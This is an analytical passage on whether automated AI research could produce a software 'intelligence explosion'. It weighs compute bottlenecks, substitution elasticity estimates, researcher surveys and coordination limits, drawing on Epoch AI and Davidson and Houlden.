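Erdil and Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that software would improve less than tenfold on a fixed stock of chips, because research needs experiments as well as thinking and one can't fully replace the other. If they are right, none of the ceilings in the comparison can be reached without more compute.

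The crucial quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is 1 or above, enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments, but below 1 the scarcer input eventually limits progress. Nobody has a good estimate for AI research, so Erdil and Barnett point to American manufacturing, where economists put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. They say an elasticity that low would end a software explosion within one order of magnitude of improvement.

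A simple calculation supports them. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally at the start and the elasticity is 0.7. On a fixed stock of chips, ten times as much thinking multiplies total research input by only 2.4, and unlimited thinking multiplies it by only about five. With Davidson and Houlden's median values for the other parameters, progress stops accelerating once software has slightly more than doubled. They assume an elasticity of exactly 1, and in their model the acceleration lasts for 1.8 OOMs.

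As further evidence, Erdil and Barnett note that software efficiency and experiment compute had both been growing about three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments drive software progress. They add that better programming tools had automated parts of research without dramatically accelerating it.

Both points look weaker in 2026. If software is improving tenfold a year, the two growth rates no longer match. AI has also begun to change how quickly some developers work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But research involves more than coding, and faster coding makes a shortage of experiments more of a problem.

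The main reply from Davidson and Houlden's side is that AI researchers expect larger gains. In a survey of five researchers, the typical answer implied that fully automating AI research would make software progress about ten times as fast. The calculation above allows at most a fivefold increase, even with unlimited thinking. Five guesses are weak evidence, but an elasticity taken from factories is hardly stronger. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that AI research might be unusual and have an elasticity of 1 or more.

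Epoch AI's 2026 survey, by Anson Ho, takes a middle position. Faster measured progress implies higher returns to research, which makes an explosion more likely. But if much of that progress came from enlarging training runs, research contributed less to it, and an explosion becomes less likely. Ho leans towards strong bottlenecks but still gives about a 15% chance to five OOMs of software progress in a year, which is more than GATE's ceiling allows in total.

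Even with enough compute, organising the research could be a bottleneck. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that progress with millions of AI researchers may depend on how well developers can divide their work and recombine the results. Davidson and Houlden include a fixed penalty for working in parallel, but Trammell argues that models of an intelligence explosion leave out the technology for coordinating such work. If that technology improves slowly, software could stall well below its ceiling.
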